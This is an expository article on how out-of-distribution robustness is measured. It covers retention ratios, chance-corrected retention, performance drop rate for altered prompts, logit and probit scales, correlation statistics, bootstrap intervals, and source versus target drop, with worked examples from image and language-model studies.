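# Metrics for out-of-distribution generalisation: performance retained, ID/OOD correlation and alignment, and the choice of baseline

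## Accuracy before and after a distribution shift

Out-of-distribution generalisation is a machine learning model's ability to keep working on data that differ from its training data. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers train a classifier on labelled examples and then count how often it is right on examples it has not seen. When the new examples come from a different source, such as another hospital or another camera, the score usually falls. Researchers can measure that fall in several ways, which can lead to different conclusions about which of two models copes better or whether a change in training helped.

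All of these measures start from in-distribution (ID) accuracy, which is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on data from a different source. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, write D for the training distribution and D′ for the other one. A model's accuracy on either distribution is the probability that it correctly labels a random example from that distribution. A finite test set gives only an estimate of this probability. With 10,000 test images, the 95% margin of error is at most about one percentage point, so sampling error does not explain a fall of ten points.

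A distribution shift occurs when the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y differs between training and testing, so that P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, distinguishes some common patterns. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to labels does not, as when a new scanner gives the same tumours a different tint. Under label shift, the classes change in frequency but each class looks the same. Under concept shift, the rule changes, so the same input should now get a different label.

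Real shifts often mix these. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2020) assembles ten datasets with the kinds of shift that occur in deployment. In one, a model is trained to recognise tumour tissue on slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from a hospital outside the training data. Standard training gave an average accuracy of 93.2% on the familiar hospitals and 70.3% on the new one.

How bad 70.3% is depends on chance accuracy, the accuracy of random guessing. Guessing uniformly among k classes is right 1/k of the time, whatever the mix of classes in the test set, though always naming the most common class does better when the classes are imbalanced. The tumour task has two classes, so chance is 50%, and the model kept less than half of its lead over guessing. Miller and colleagues later trained many networks on the same task and found models with 95% ID accuracy whose OOD accuracy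 ranged from about 50% to 95%. The worst of them did about as well as guessing at the new hospital. On a test set with 200 classes, chance is 0.5%, so 50% would be a strong result.

### Two practices under one name

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has no settled meaning. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, notes that some authors reserve it for classes absent from training, while others also apply it to familiar classes in a new style or setting. This matters for measurement because two quite different experiments are both called OOD generalisation. Detecting OOD inputs so that a system can reject them is a separate problem from classifying them correctly.

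One experiment tests a fixed classifier on new data with the same set of labels. The standard example uses ImageNet, a collection of over 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 object categories. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set, called ImageNetV2, by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and period, paid crowd workers to check the labels, and kept 10,000 images. They then tested existing classifiers on the new set without retraining them. The accuracy of ResNet-152, a widely used network, fell from 78.3% on the original test set to 67.0% on the new one. Every model became substantially less accurate, but their ranking hardly changed.

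Part of that loss came from the test set. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) examined how Recht and colleagues matched the difficulty of new images to old ones, using the share of crowd workers who accepted each label. Each share was noisy because it came from only a few workers. Some doubtful images were included because their measured share was too high by chance, which made the new set harder than intended. After correction for this bias, about 3.6 points of an original 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

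A fixed classifier can be tested on a new dataset only if the labels match those it was trained on. If the new test set covers only some of the training classes, researchers have to recompute ID accuracy on those classes alone. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?*, Ponnock (2026) trained image models on 100 ImageNet classes, but one of the shifted test sets, ImageNet-A, covers only 15 of them. Accuracy on ImageNet-A should therefore be compared with ID accuracy on those 15 classes.

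The other experiment keeps the network's internal features and replaces the classifier. It uses linear probes, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced to examine what each layer of a network contributes. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), Harun, Lee and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and froze it. They then fed it labelled images from another dataset, for instance 102 species of flower, and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from the outputs of one layer. They call the probe's accuracy on held-out flower images OOD accuracy. They trained 8,604 probes across the layers of 64 networks to study the tunnel effect, a fall in OOD probe accuracy towards the end of a network.

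A probe's accuracy and ResNet-152's 67.0% measure different things. The 67.0% is the accuracy of a finished classifier, using its original 1,000 labels, with no adaptation to the test photographs. An 11-layer convolutional network trained by Harun and colleagues reached 70.6% on the flowers, but only after a probe was trained on labelled flowers. Without the probe, the network's accuracy would be undefined, because none of its outputs stands for a flower species in the new dataset. The probe result is evidence that the frozen features contain usable information about flowers, but it doesn't indicate whether the original classifier would stay accurate on photographs from a different camera.

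The difference between two accuracies is also harder to interpret when the task changes. ImageNet and ImageNetV2 contain different data but share a task, so the difference is a loss on that task, whereas moving from ImageNet-100 to flowers changes both the data and the task. The same 11-layer network, probed in the same way, scored 85.4% on STL-10, which has ten broad classes, and 33.1% on CUB-200, which has 200 species of bird. Chance accuracy is 10% on STL-10 and 0.5% on CUB-200. The features were identical, so the 52-point gap comes from the datasets and not from any difference in how well the network generalises.

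*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) had earlier used much the same procedure, training logistic regression on frozen features for twelve new datasets, and called the result transfer accuracy. That name would have avoided some confusion, though the line between transfer and OOD generalisation is not perfectly sharp. One of the OOD datasets used by Harun and colleagues, ImageNet-R, shows ImageNet's own object classes in other forms, such as paintings and sculptures. If the network was pretrained on all of ImageNet, a probe trained on ImageNet-R learns classes that the network has already seen in a different style.

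### Why OOD accuracy alone does not isolate robustness

Even when the labels match and the classifier is fixed, comparing two models' OOD accuracies can mislead about which is more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Model A has an accuracy of 0.80 on the standard test set and 0.75 on the shifted one, while model B has 0.90 and 0.76. Model B has the higher OOD accuracy, but its accuracy fell by 14 percentage points under the shift, compared with only 5 for model A.

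Taori and colleagues would call A the more robust model. They argue that ID accuracy is a confounder, because a model that is better at the task in general will tend to score higher on any version of it, shifted or not. If a new training method raises OOD accuracy by two points, the whole gain may come from this general improvement. They therefore measure effective robustness, the OOD accuracy a model has beyond what its ID accuracy predicts. Ponnock later uses the same term for OOD accuracy divided by ID accuracy, and warns readers of the clash.

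A good argument against all this is that a hospital choosing between A and B, and expecting patients like those in the shifted test set, should take B, which will be right about one more patient in every hundred. It doesn't matter to the patients where B's accuracy came from. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) similarly defines the problem as finding the model that performs best on the test distribution. Koh and colleagues state high OOD performance as their goal, so they tune their models on a separate shifted validation set and accept slightly lower ID scores. Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, go further and recommend raising ID accuracy to improve OOD accuracy, because across 172 pairs of datasets they never saw better ID performance systematically bring worse OOD performance.

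The two positions mostly concern different decisions. OOD accuracy is the right metric for choosing a model to deploy under a known shift, but a poor one for judging whether a training method protects against shifts, because it also reflects everything else that makes a classifier good. Some researchers require both accuracy and retention. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) counts a model as robust only if its ImageNet accuracy is at least 75% and it keeps at least 90% of its ID accuracy under shift. Model A would pass because it keeps 94% (0.75/0.80), while Model B, which keeps 84%, would fail despite its higher OOD accuracy.

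*Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists OOD accuracy and the difference between accuracy before and after the shift as standard measures for language models. Using even this simple difference means assuming that a percentage point is worth the same everywhere on the scale.

### Logit and probit scales

Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty. Going from 98% to 99% removes half of all the errors. Kornblith and colleagues therefore work with the logit of an accuracy p, the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

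logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

When accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.51, its logit rises from 0 to 0.04. An increase from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the logit from 3.89 to 4.60, almost eighteen times as much. Adding a given amount to the logit always multiplies the odds of a correct prediction by the same factor.

The probit is a similar transformation with a different curve. The probit of p is Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so the probit of 0.50 is 0 and that of 0.975 is 1.96. Miller and colleagues plot accuracies on this scale because a quantity confined between 0 and 1 cannot follow a straight line indefinitely. The probit stretches that range to run from minus to plus infinity, which made their straight-line fits much tighter.

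The choice of scale can change a verdict. The table takes three models from Recht and colleagues and converts their accuracies to logits.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop in points | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 0.58 |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.62 |

PNASNet, the most accurate model, had the smallest drop on ImageNetV2 in percentage points but the largest in logits. Its odds of a correct answer fell by 46%, compared with 40% for AlexNet. Both measurements are correct, so a claim that better models are "more robust" on ImageNetV2 is incomplete without the scale used.

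### Correlation and fit

Several of the measures ask whether ID and OOD accuracy move together over a collection of cases. The usual statistic is the Pearson correlation. For paired values xᵢ (ID accuracy) and yᵢ (OOD accuracy) with means x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1 and reaches either end only when the points lie exactly on a sloping straight line. For example, r is 0.83 for four invented models with ID accuracies of 60, 70, 80 and 90% and OOD accuracies of 10, 12, 15 and 60%. These numbers imitate a pattern that Taori and colleagues found on ImageNet-A, which contains only photographs that one particular network misclassified. Models weaker than that network score near chance, and accuracy rises steeply among stronger ones.

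Spearman's correlation, ρ, is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. In the invented example, the models rank in the same order on both tests, so ρ is exactly 1 even though the points are far from a line. If the two best models swapped places on the shifted test, ρ would fall to 0.8. Since ρ depends only on order, converting percentages to logits or probits does not change it, though it can change r.

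R² measures how well a fitted line accounts for the OOD accuracies:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ŷᵢ is the value that the line predicts. For an ordinary least-squares line with a single predictor it equals r², which gives 0.68 for the four invented models. Miller and colleagues report 0.996 for 219 real models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, on probit axes.

None of these statistics measures how much accuracy the models lose. The three models in the table have a Pearson correlation above 0.999, even though each lost more than ten points. The correlation would be the same if every model lost another thirty points.

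A correlation also depends on what each point represents. For Harun and colleagues, each point is a layer of one network, with an ID probe and an OOD probe at that layer. Miller and colleagues mostly use one point per trained model, but in one experiment they evaluate each network after every pass through the training data, so each point is a checkpoint, a snapshot of one model partway through training. In the main comparison by Kornblith and colleagues, each point is one network, with its accuracy averaged over twelve datasets. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict OOD performance without labels, allows correlations across models or across test datasets.

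A correlation of r = 0.9 between ID and OOD accuracy supports different conclusions depending on whether it is computed across layers or across models. Across the layers of one network, it means that layers with higher ID probe accuracy tend to have higher OOD probe accuracy too, but it doesn't show whether a network with higher ID accuracy would do better on the new data. Across models, it means that the more accurate models tend to remain more accurate after the shift. It doesn't show what happens inside any of them.

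## The share of in-distribution accuracy that is retained

The most common way to express how much accuracy a model loses under a shift is as a share of what it had to begin with. Retention relative to ID accuracy, or retention for short, is

retention = 100 × OOD accuracy / ID accuracy

where both accuracies belong to the same model. ResNet-152 scored 78.3% on ImageNet and 67.0% on ImageNetV2, so it retained 85.6% of its ID accuracy. The other 14.4% is its relative drop.

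Papers on language models usually report the drop and call it the performance drop rate (PDR). *PromptRobust* (2023) introduced the name for attacks on prompts, the instructions that a user gives to a model:

PDR = 1 − (score with the altered prompt / score with the original prompt)

Altering a prompt is a distribution shift in the sense that the inputs change while the right answers stay the same. *PromptRobust* studies altered prompts across nine language models and 13 datasets. The datasets use different scoring rules and the models score differently on the original prompts, so drops in points are hard to compare.

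*Too Big to Fool* (Samsami, Richter and colleagues, 2024) argues for dividing the drop in accuracy by the starting accuracy. The paper added false hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "the correct answer is A" when it was B, and measured how much accuracy eight language models lost. If one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 60% to 55%, both lose five points, but their relative drops are 6.25% and 8.33%, and the paper argues that the two losses should not count as equal. *CHAOS* (2025), a benchmark for models that read charts, likewise gives the model with the lower starting accuracy a lower robustness score for the same drop in points. The main finding of *Too Big to Fool* is that larger models had smaller relative drops than smaller models from the same family. This doesn't depend much on the division, because the smaller models tended to lose more points as well.

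Ratios of this kind remain common. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images. It kept 95% of its normal performance under the strongest change in gravity and 33% under the strongest image blur. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detectors, alters images at several strengths, plots performance against strength, and divides the average height of the curve by the score on unaltered images. If a detector scores 0.50 on unaltered images and 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20 at three evenly spaced strengths, the result is 0.75. If it instead scored 0.375 at all three strengths, the result would be the same, so the ratio does not show the sharp drop at high strength.

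### Accuracy lost and errors gained

Each point of accuracy lost adds a point of error, and ranking models by the relative increase in their errors can reverse the ranking by share of accuracy retained. In the example from Samsami and colleagues, the model that falls from 80% to 75% goes from 20 errors per hundred questions to 25, an increase of a quarter. The model that falls from 60% to 55% goes from 40 errors to 45, an increase of an eighth. The stronger model therefore ranks worse by relative increase in errors, even though it retains a larger share of its accuracy.

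If a model's accuracy falls from A in distribution to A − d out of distribution, with A and d written as fractions, its retention is 1 − d/A and its error rate grows by a factor of 1 + d/(1 − A). For a fixed d, a higher A raises both numbers, so the model looks more robust by retention but less robust by error growth.

The conflict also arises when the drops are unequal. Suppose model A falls from 50% to 40% and model B from 90% to 78%.

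| Measure | Model A | Model B | Smaller loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | 80.0% | 86.7% | B |
| Points lost | 10 | 12 | A |
| OOD error / ID error | 1.20 | 2.20 | A |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.41 | 0.93 | A |

Retention is the only one of these measures of change on which B does better. B is still much more accurate under the shift, at 78% against A's 40%, so the other measures are not a reason to use A. If staff have to correct every mistake, the shift more than doubles their work with B and increases it by a fifth with A. Retention also tends to rise with ID accuracy when models lie on one trend line, so a high figure may reflect a generally better model rather than special resistance to the shift.

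For models that predict a number rather than a class, researchers often use a ratio of errors instead. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) tests models that estimate one quantity, such as heart rate, from several sensors. It divides the average error with one faulty sensor by the average error with none, so 1 means no loss. This ratio can be worse for the more accurate model. A model whose error rises from 1 to 3 beats per minute would get a ratio of 3, while a model whose error rises from 4 to 8 would get 2, despite being less accurate in both conditions. The paper therefore also reports the average error. Because averaging over faults can hide one early failure, it also identifies the mildest fault that makes a model no better than always predicting the training average. Every model tested became worse than that simple prediction in at least one setting.

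### Subtracting chance from both scores

Ponnock describes retention as the fraction of a model's skill that survives the shift, but plain retention also counts answers that are correct by chance. Its practical floor therefore differs between datasets. On a two-class task, a model that falls from 90% to 50% accuracy does no better than guessing, yet it retains 50/90, or 55.6%, of its ID accuracy. A fall from 90% to chance would leave 11.1% with ten classes and 0.1% with 1,000.

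Chance-corrected retention removes the problem by subtracting chance accuracy, c, from both scores:

chance-corrected retention = 100 × (OOD accuracy − c) / (ID accuracy − c)

Chance-corrected retention is (OOD accuracy − c)/(ID accuracy − c), where c is the accuracy of guessing. It is 100% for a model that loses no accuracy and 0% for one that falls to chance. The correction matters more when c is larger relative to ID accuracy. For ResNet-152, with 1,000 classes, plain and corrected retention are both about 86%. On the tumour slides that Koh and colleagues used, where accuracy fell from 93.2% to 70.3% and chance is 50%, plain retention is 75.4% and corrected retention is 47.0%.

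*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) gives an example of two classifiers with the same relative drop in accuracy but very different losses relative to chance. On a two-class task, where chance is 0.50, one falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and the other from 0.95 to 0.792. Both drop by about 16.7%, but the first loses all of its above-chance accuracy and the second loses 35.2%. The paper measures how linear probes deteriorate as the hospital and the diagnosis become more closely correlated in the training data, and it replaces an existing measure based on relative drops with a chance-corrected one. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. With k classes, always predicting the most common one then scores only 1/k, so the chance level is clear even when the classes are imbalanced.

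Correcting for chance can change how an experiment's results are interpreted. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) deleted every noun from tests of natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. RoBERTa, an older language model, was fine-tuned on two of the datasets and scored 87.8% on MNLI, which has three possible answers, and 70.8% on RTE, which has two. Without nouns, it kept 72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI and 19% on RTE. Its plain retention was about 83% on MNLI and 76% on RTE. The plain figures suggest that RoBERTa does almost equally well on both datasets without nouns, although it is close to guessing on RTE.

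Subtracting chance does not explain why accuracy fell. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that the altered text made some models favour a single answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of MNLI items without nouns, compared with 52% on the original text, and its chance-corrected retention was 22%. The researchers then subtracted each answer's average score over the whole test set before picking the highest-scoring answer, which cancels any constant preference, and retention rose to 49%. The 22% describes what a user of the unadjusted model would get, but the 49% is a better guide to how much useful information the model still extracts from the text.

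High retention can also come from a weakness in the test. With nouns removed, every model that answered without first reasoning kept 36–72% of its above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14–29% on ANLI, a dataset built to fool strong models. MNLI contains cues, such as negation in the second sentence, that often reveal the answer, so a model may not need the nouns. To test this explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items that no model could have seen in training. All eight large language models kept more of their performance on items in MNLI's style than on items without its cues.

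A model can score below chance. One that always followed Samsami and colleagues' false hints would get every question wrong, and its chance-corrected retention would be negative. Scoring rules other than accuracy have their own chance levels. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) applies the same chance correction to image classifiers after removing features such as texture. Where an image can have several labels, the study finds the chance score by simulating random predictions.

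### Scaling between two fixed anchors

Chance-corrected retention compares each model with its own ID score. An alternative is to fix both ends of the scale for every model:

scaled score = 100 × (s − L) / (U − L)

Here s is the raw score, L is a lower anchor and U is an upper anchor. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), a study of training data for language models, sets L to the chance score and U to a perfect score so that it can compare tests with different numbers of answer options. On this scale, a two-class model's score falls from 80 to 0 when its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%.

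Anchors are especially useful in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Its total reward, or return, has no natural zero and may be negative. In a robot-pushing task used by Chen and colleagues, random actions give a return of −146.2, while a policy trained with a standard method gets −23.97 without a shift. If a shift reduced that policy to random behaviour, plain division would give a "retention" of 610%, whereas a score anchored at those two returns would fall from 100 to 0.

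The result then depends on what the anchors stand for. Chen and colleagues take theirs from several kinds of source:

| Task | Lower anchor | Upper anchor | Meaning of the upper anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | −20.27 | 3,234.3 | Return of an expert policy |
| CarRacing | −30.44 | 900 | Threshold for solving the task |
| Pusher | −146.2 | −23.97 | Return of a standard trained policy without a shift |

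A score of 100 means expert performance on Hopper but only ordinary performance on Pusher. A return of 450 on CarRacing gives a score of 52. If the upper anchor were 700 instead of 900, the same return would score 66. Chen and colleagues don't cap the scores, so a policy that beats the upper anchor scores above 100.

The choice of anchors can change which method has the highest average across tasks, although it cannot change the ranking within one task, where every score goes through the same linear conversion. Suppose method X scores 60 and 30 on two tasks, method Y scores 40 and 45, and both lower anchors are 0. If both upper anchors are 100, X leads with an average of 45 to Y's 42.5. If the second task's upper anchor is 50 instead, Y leads with an average of 65 to X's 60.

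Dividing a model's scaled score under a shift by its scaled score without one cancels U − L and leaves

(s_shifted − L) / (s_original − L)

The percentage retained therefore depends only on the lower anchor. Chance-corrected retention is the case in which L is chance accuracy.

### Averaging ratios

Benchmarks often combine several shifts into one figure, and the order of averaging and dividing can change that figure a great deal. If a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 76% on one dataset and from 10% to 5% on another, it retains 95% on the first and 50% on the second, so the mean of the ratios is 72.5%. Averaging the accuracies before dividing gives 40.5/45, or 90%.

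The ratio of means is itself a weighted average of the two retentions, with weights in proportion to the baselines. Here the dataset with the 80% baseline gets eight ninths of the weight:

(8/9) × 95% + (1/9) × 50% = 90%

If the test sets are the same size, the 90% figure means that the model gives 90% as many correct answers as it did originally. The 72.5% figure suits a benchmark in which each shift should count equally, but it gives a lot of influence to datasets on which the model was already poor. If the second dataset has ten classes, its 10% baseline accuracy is already at chance level, so the 50% retention does not measure lost ability.

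Brandt and colleagues use the geometric mean to average ratios from different datasets. For two ratios, it is the square root of their product, which is 68.9% in this example. Unlike the arithmetic mean, it leads to the same conclusion when the ratios are inverted. If one score halves and another doubles, dividing the new scores by the old ones gives 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean of 1.25 would be read as an overall gain. Dividing the old scores by the new ones gives 2 and 0.5, and the same mean of 1.25 would now be read as a loss. The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. However, a single ratio of zero makes the geometric mean zero.

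### Drop rates for single examples

Papers use the name PDR for both a whole-dataset measure and a per-example one. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (2025) divides the total number of correct answers with the altered instruction by the total with the original one, then subtracts the result from 1. Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, examine the version that calculates a PDR for each example and then averages them.

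One of the two faults they identify is that PDR is asymmetric, because a drop can never exceed 100% but a gain has no limit. If an example's score falls from 0.8 to 0.1, its PDR is 87.5%, whereas a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 gives a PDR of −700%. In a dataset with one example of each kind, the average score stays at 0.45, but the average PDR is about −306%, which looks like a large improvement.

The other fault is that PDR is undefined when the original score is zero and the new one is not, which happens often when each answer is scored as right or wrong. Of the seven models that Ackerman and colleagues tested on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best answered 39% of the original questions correctly, so the denominator was zero for at least 61% of the questions for every model. They assign a PDR of 0 when the model also gets every variant wrong, but when it gets some variants right, the example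 drops out of the average.

Those exclusions bias the result towards a loss. If a model answers five of ten questions correctly, and rewording makes one right answer wrong and one wrong answer right, accuracy is still 50% and the dataset's PDR is 0. For single questions, the lost answer has a PDR of 100%, the eight unchanged answers have 0%, and the gained answer is excluded because its PDR is undefined. The average over the remaining nine is 11.1% instead of 0.

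As a replacement, Ackerman and colleagues propose Cohen's h, a standard statistical measure of the difference between two proportions:

h = 2 arcsin(√p_new) − 2 arcsin(√p_old)

Dividing Cohen's h by π gives a score between −1 and 1. A fall in accuracy from 0.8 to 0.1 scores −0.5, a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 scores 0.5, and the score is still defined when either accuracy is zero. Averaging the absolute values as well shows how much the rises and falls cancel out. For Mixtral on PopQA, the average score was −0.04 but the average absolute value was 0.16. Rewording often changed whether its answers were right, in both directions, with little effect on overall accuracy.

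The sign of PDR also matters, because PDR is negative when a score improves. In *J&H* (2025), a study of legal questions, adding correct legal provisions to the prompt raised one model's accuracy from 0.679 to 0.834, for a PDR of −22.83%. *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) uses the absolute value of PDR in a combined risk score, so improvements count as risk. They can count for more than losses, because doubling a score gives an absolute PDR of 100%, while halving it gives 50%.

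*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) averages PDR over individual examples, but its printed formula divides the original score by the altered score. Taken literally, this gives −700% for a fall from 0.8 to 0.1. The paper's text treats higher values as greater sensitivity, which fits the usual formula, so the printed version may be an error.

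Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested nine models on six datasets and found that PDR was lowest on the easiest dataset and highest on the hardest. Relative drops tend to produce this pattern even when models lose the same number of points on every dataset. A five-point loss is a relative drop of 5% from the models' average of 97% on IMDB, a set of film reviews, and 11% from their average of 45% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The study's main measure counts how often a model gives the same answer under all 24 variants of a question, so it does not divide by accuracy. Models were also more consistent on this measure on the datasets where they scored higher.

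### Intervals for a ratio

Retention is a ratio of two estimated accuracies, so its confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in both. A common method is the paired bootstrap, which applies when each test item is scored in both its original and an altered form, such as a question with its nouns deleted. Researchers resample the items with replacement to get a set of the same size, compute both accuracies on that set, and divide the altered accuracy by the original. After several thousand repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the ratios give a 95% interval.

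*SPARC* (2026), a study of matching images with text, follows this procedure with 5,000 resamples and recomputes both the numerator and the denominator each time. It resamples whole images, each with all its captions, because captions of the same image are not independent. *Concise-9B* (2026) resamples mathematics problems in the same way for ratios of sums. *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) recommends resampling whole recordings when several test questions come from one recording.

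Pairing matters because the two scores usually move together. Suppose that a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly before a change and 600 afterwards, with 580 right both times. Its retention is 75%. The change cost it 220 correct answers and gained it 20. An approximate interval is available without resampling through the delta method, which *Methods for confidence interval estimation of a ratio parameter* describes and which replaces a curved function by a straight line near the estimate. For the logarithm of retention, it gives a standard error of

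√((220 + 20) / (800 × 600)) ≈ 0.022

and hence a 95% interval from 71.8% to 78.4%. Treating the scores as if they came from two unrelated sets of 1,000 questions would widen the interval to 70.7–79.6%.

ImageNet and ImageNetV2 contain different photographs, so their images can't be paired and the bootstrap has to resample each test set separately. ResNet-152 retains 85.6% of its ImageNet accuracy on ImageNetV2, with an interval of 84.3–86.8% by the delta method. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from ImageNetV2, which has 10,000 images, compared with 50,000 in the original test set.

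Retention is unreliable when its denominator may be close to zero, which is a particular risk after subtracting chance. Suppose a two-class model has 53% ID accuracy and 51.5% OOD accuracy, measured on separate sets of 1,000 examples. Its chance-corrected retention is 1.5/3, or 50%. But the margin of error on the ID accuracy is about 3.1 points, so the data are compatible with a model that was only guessing on the ID set and had no above-chance accuracy to retain.

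Fieller's method, an older technique for ratios, shows this. As *A review of instrumental variable estimators for Mendelian randomization* explains, its interval can be an ordinary range, everything outside a range, or the whole number line. In this example, it rules out only values between roughly −1,500% and −86%. A percentile bootstrap would return two finite limits and could make the estimate look more informative than it is. Plain retention for the same model is 97.2%, with a fairly narrow interval, but most of that figure comes from accuracy expected by chance.

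To compare two models, researchers should compute the difference between their retentions on each resample, using the same items for both. All of these intervals treat the trained models as fixed, so they do not show how much retention would vary if researchers trained the same network again from a different random start. That variation matters for any claim about a training method, so Chen and colleagues train each method in their main comparison five times.

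## What the shifted score is compared with

The performance a model loses to a shift is the difference between its score on the new data and the score it would have had on that data without the shift. This counterfactual score can't be observed, so researchers need a substitute. They usually use the model's own score on its source domain, the kind of data it was trained on, which is why retention is calculated from ID accuracy. Alternatives include the score of a model trained on the target domain (the new kind of data), human accuracy, the score of one fixed reference model, the score of a deliberately simple predictor, and a trend line fitted to many models.

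Many studies still report only the drop from the source score. *TrustAgent-RFF* (2026), which identifies radio transmitters from their signals, reports a mean drop of 38.7 percentage points over 30 combinations of dataset and network. On one dataset, two networks were slightly more accurate on the target than on the source. The shift may not have hurt their accuracy, or it may have lowered it on target data that were easier to begin with. In *Plaintext Structure Vulnerability* (2025), which identifies the cipher behind an encrypted text, a standard classification score fell by 84–88% of its source value when models trained on other datasets were tested on one called Random_100. If ciphers are harder to tell apart on Random_100, a model trained there would also score low, and the shift would explain less of the fall.

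### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separate these possibilities with three scores. SS is the score of a model trained and tested on the source domain, TT is the score of a model trained and tested on the target domain, and ST is the score of the source-trained model on the target. They define two drops:

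source drop = SS − ST

target drop = TT − ST

In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. A model trained on B would score 80 on B, and a model trained on C would score 70 on C.

| Shift | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop | SS − TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 90 | 75 | 80 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| A to C | 90 | 75 | 70 | 15 | −5 | 20 |

The source drop is 15 points in both cases. On B, ten of those points reflect a harder domain, and the model is only five points worse than one trained there. On C, it beats the model trained there. In general,

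source drop = target drop + (SS − TT)

The last term uses only models tested on the domain they were trained on. It measures how much harder the target domain is than the source, so it is the part of the source drop that comes from test-set difficulty.

Calderon and colleagues sort shifts into four scenarios by whether the source drop and the target drop are positive. Both are positive in the "classic" scenario, only the source drop in the "observed" one, only the target drop in the "unobserved" one, and neither in the "no challenge" one. The unobserved scenario is easy to miss in practice. If a model trained on C scores 70 on C and 80 on A, its user sees a ten-point gain, although a model trained on A would have scored 90 there.

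The target drop can be negative, even though a model should do best on the domain it was trained on. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a model trained on elementary mathematics problems might solve the few easy ones in a graduate-level test, while a model trained only on graduate-level problems might learn nothing because they are too hard. Random variation between training runs can also produce negative drops when the shift has little effect.

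### How much of the source drop is target difficulty

To measure both drops, Calderon and colleagues assembled seven language tasks with five or six domains each. In sentiment analysis, for example, the domains are reviews of airlines, books and four other kinds of product. Within a task, every domain has the same amount of labelled training data, so each can serve as source or target. They tested more than 14,000 domain shifts across 21 models. Twelve were smaller models fine-tuned on the source domain, and nine were large language models of the time, including GPT-4, that were given only a few source examples in the prompt.

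The classic scenario was the most common for fine-tuned models and made up more than half of the shifts in most tasks. All four scenarios were common for the prompted models, which also had smaller average drops. The next table gives the results for fine-tuned models. R² is the share of the variation in each drop that the difference in difficulty, SS − TT, accounts for.

| Task | Average drop (points) | R² for source drop | R² for target drop |
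|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment about specific aspects | 22.99 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Sentiment analysis | 3.45 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Natural language inference | 2.72 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| Title generation | 1.24 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Summarisation | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Question answering | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Question generation | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.02 |

In five of the seven tasks, the ones with the smallest average drops, target difficulty accounts for at least three quarters of the variation in the source drop. It accounts for only 27% in the task with the largest drop, judging sentiment about particular aspects of a product. For the prompted models, it accounts for between 71% and 99% in every task.

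Some of this relationship is built in, because SS − TT is one of the two parts of the source drop. If the other part, the target drop, varied just as much and was uncorrelated with SS − TT, R² would still be 0.5. Calderon and colleagues also point out that a high R² doesn't show that the shift is harmless. Suppose that every shift in a task had a target drop of ten points, while the difference in difficulty ranged from 0 to 20. The source drops would range from 10 to 30, and R² would be 1 even though every shift was harmful.

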